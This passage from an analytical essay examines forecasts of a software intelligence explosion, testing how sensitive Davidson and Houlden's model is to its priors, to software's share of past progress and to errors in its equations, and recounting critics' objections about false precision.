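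However, a forecaster who wants a longer tail on the ceiling might not believe her own result. In a run that only just succeeds, software doubles every six or seven minutes at its peak. That can't happen if training a new model takes even a day, so she also has to decide how short a round of improvement can be. She doesn't need to do this in the basic model, because none of its ceilings is high enough to make the problem this severe.

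A simple test supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to draw r and p independently. If β, the rate at which discoveries get harder, is known to be 0.25, then r is always four times p. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises to about 62%, mainly because runs with a low r now also have a low p and so slow down more gently. The chance of ten years stays close to 18%, because a high p speeds up the acceleration but also makes the final slowdown near the ceiling more severe.

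### Two variants with different results

Davidson and Houlden published two variants of their model, and only one of them changes the headline numbers much.

In the first version, the company uses part of each software improvement to speed up training. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, it now has to double six times. The same rule also softens slowdowns, since a company whose progress is slowing can let training runs take longer. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one is 19%, compared with 17% in the basic version run alongside it. The basic version gave 18% in the main results, so part of the difference may be random variation between sets of runs.

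In the second variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. This variant gives a 59% probability of fitting three years of progress into one year, and a 32% probability of fitting in ten.

The gradual-start variant also uses different priors, so its bigger explosions may not be due to the gradual start. In the basic model, Davidson and Houlden had lowered r to allow for discoveries that people and weaker AI would make before ASARA. The variant simulates those discoveries, so they removed the adjustment, which raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the top of its range from 3.6 to 5.1. They also moved the ceiling three years further away, because the simulation starts earlier.

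With these higher priors but no gradual build-up, the simplified model gives about a 45% chance of ten years of progress in one year, up from 18% with the original priors. Adding the build-up lowers the figure to 32%. Davidson gave a reader the same explanation, saying that takeoff in the variant would be slower than in the basic model if the variant used the original priors.

The variant also counts any twelve-month period, including one that begins before full automation, so its 32% and the 18% are probabilities of slightly different events.

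### How much of recent progress came from software

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software supplied 50% of recent progress. Its model uses this value in every run instead of sampling from a prior, although users of the online version can change it.

If total progress stays at a tenfold increase in effective compute a year, attributing a larger share of it to software means that software was improving faster than Forethought assumed. Any given multiple of software's old pace is then faster too, so raising the share from 50% to 80% has the same effect as multiplying every initial speed-up by 1.6.

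Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a direct estimate of the share. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described each model's capability with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute with the same algorithms and data, and b measures how good the algorithms and data are. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each trained with a single recipe. Their estimates averaged 0.168. They could then subtract the effect of compute from each leading model's score to see how fast b was rising.

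Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Better software, measured by b, accounts for about 0.30 of that, or 54%, which is close to Forethought's assumption. The training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The close match may be partly luck, because the three LLaMA generations give very different values of k. The efficiency gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold a year, and software could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or 18% to 91% of the total. Other people's guesses fall in the upper half of that range. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

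| Software's share of past progress | Source | At least 3 years in one (2020–2024 pace) | At least 10 years in one (2020–2024 pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ho and colleagues, low end | 45% | 13% |
| 50% | Forethought | 57% | 18% |
| 54% | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 58% | 18% |
| 80% | *My picture of the present in AI*, upper figure | 63% | 19% |
| 91% | Ho and colleagues, high end | 64% | 20% |

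Even this very wide range moves the probabilities less than halving the top of the range for r does.

Anthropic has since released evidence that favours a larger share. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research.

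These statements can't be converted into a percentage, because the share depends on how fast training compute grew, and an upper limit on its level in one year isn't enough to calculate that growth. The limit also applies only to most of the models. A commenter in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Three older Claude models give a clearer example. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's best score was then rising by 15 points a year, so the ten-point gain equals about eight months of progress, all of it from training after pretraining. Forethought would count most of that gain as software progress. But reinforcement learning, the main method used at that stage, also takes computing power,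 so some of the gain may come from hardware.

Even if software drove a large share of past progress, AI researchers might not be able to keep up the same kind of progress. Forethought counts better data as software. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small models trained on every combination of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

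If AI researchers could improve only the models and never the data, a 50% share for software would leave them about 17% to build on, and the two probabilities would be about 45% and 13%. That assumption is too pessimistic, since much of the improvement in data came from better filtering and selection, which AI could also do. The experiments also covered only pretraining and used at most 10^19 operations each, about a millionth as many as a leading company's training run uses.

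### The size of a year

Ho and colleagues also provide a check on the unit in which Forethought states its results. They found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. With their average value of k, a year at the earlier pace is equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training compute, close to the tenfold increase that Forethought uses for 2020–2024. A year at the later pace is equivalent to about a sixtyfold increase, or 1.8 OOMs.

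Ten years at the 2025 pace would therefore take about 18 OOMs of progress, but Forethought's most distant ceiling is 16 OOMs away. If "years" means years like 2025, the chance of fitting ten years into one falls from 18% to zero under the same priors, and the chance of fitting in three falls to a little over 40%.

The conversion is only as accurate as the estimate of k, and the change of pace in 2024 could be partly noise. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. The direction of the effect is still clear, because faster AI progress uses up more of the distance to the ceiling each year. A forecaster who updates the baseline without updating the threshold therefore makes a much bolder claim.

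### The dispute over false precision

The critic who questioned Forethought's ranges for the ceiling also thought the analysis was far more elaborate than the evidence justified. The paper is about 40 pages long and includes a growth model and a Monte Carlo simulation, but several of its inputs are guesses, and some estimates of the initial speed-up come from asking five people.

Davidson replied that the model is tiny and most of the length comes from estimating each input in several ways. He argued that leaving out the simulation would have made the forecast worse, because he would have understood less well what his own guesses implied. It would also have been harder for other people to change an assumption and see what happened. He accepted that readers might overestimate the evidence. He had cut some repeated warnings from an earlier draft after reviewers called them excessive. He also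 removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be.

Another commenter compared the problem to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when the length of its side is uncertain by 10%. He argued that if errors in the inputs multiply, an honest guess at the answer is better than a calculation. Davidson answered that his results have only one significant figure, and that four inputs don't interact in complicated enough ways for this to be a problem.

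The sensitivity figures give each side some support. The 60% is almost a restatement of the priors, as the critic suspected. It comes from a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up and a range for r centred just above 1, and Davidson and Houlden could have chosen somewhat different ranges without contradicting any measurement. But few people would have guessed that halving the top of the range for r cuts the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 3%, while doubling the initial speed-up adds only two percentage points. A forecaster who guessed 20% without doing the calculation would be relying on the same assumptions without knowing which mattered.

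A computational physicist raised a similar objection to the model behind AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. That model is about timelines rather than takeoff, but one of its curves, for the length of tasks that AI can complete, works like Forethought's equations with r above 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

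The starting point doesn't affect those 45 months. Someone tested this by cutting the initial length of tasks that AI could complete from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median forecast for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The forecasters gave this type of curve about 40% of the weight and put no uncertainty on the 10%. The physicist also fitted two different curves to the same 11 measurements. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks that take a person a few months.

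Lifland, who built the model with a colleague, agreed to several corrections and added uncertainty about the 10% in a later version, but he still disagreed with the physicist about method. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model, and its forecasters now adjust the new model's output by hand to allow for what it omits.

### When the equations are wrong

Wider priors can't fix the kind of error in the physicist's example. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but uses the same equations in every run. If the equations are wrong, every run repeats the mistake, and the resulting distribution can be wide and still leave out what actually happens.

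The clearest example in Forethought's model is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips, which is set to 1 in every run. An elasticity below 1 would limit the pace of software progress. If labour and chips have equal weight, an elasticity under about 0.72 would rule out the sixfold pace needed to fit three years of progress into one, and an elasticity under about 0.81 would rule out the twentyfold pace needed to fit in ten years.

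So at an elasticity of 0.7, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one would be zero, whatever the priors on r and the ceiling. In the published simulation, a run that starts at three times the old pace can still accelerate to thirty times. Davidson argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments. If so, the true limit could be looser than the formula implies.

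A forecaster can allow for such errors by treating the model as one possibility among several. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that Forethought's equations are roughly right. She gives a 20% chance that a shortage of chips holds software below six times its old pace. For the last 10%, she imagines that superhuman AI finds some new kind of progress that past trends don't reflect, and in that case she thinks three years in one is 90% likely and ten years 70% likely. Her overall probabilities are:

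P(at least 3 years in one) = 0.7 × 57% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.1 × 90% = 49%

P(at least 10 years in one) = 0.7 × 18% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.1 × 70% = 20%

Her three-year figure is eight points lower than Forethought's. Her ten-year figure is almost the same, but more than a third of it comes from a possibility that the simulation leaves out, so refining the four priors would not make that part more accurate.
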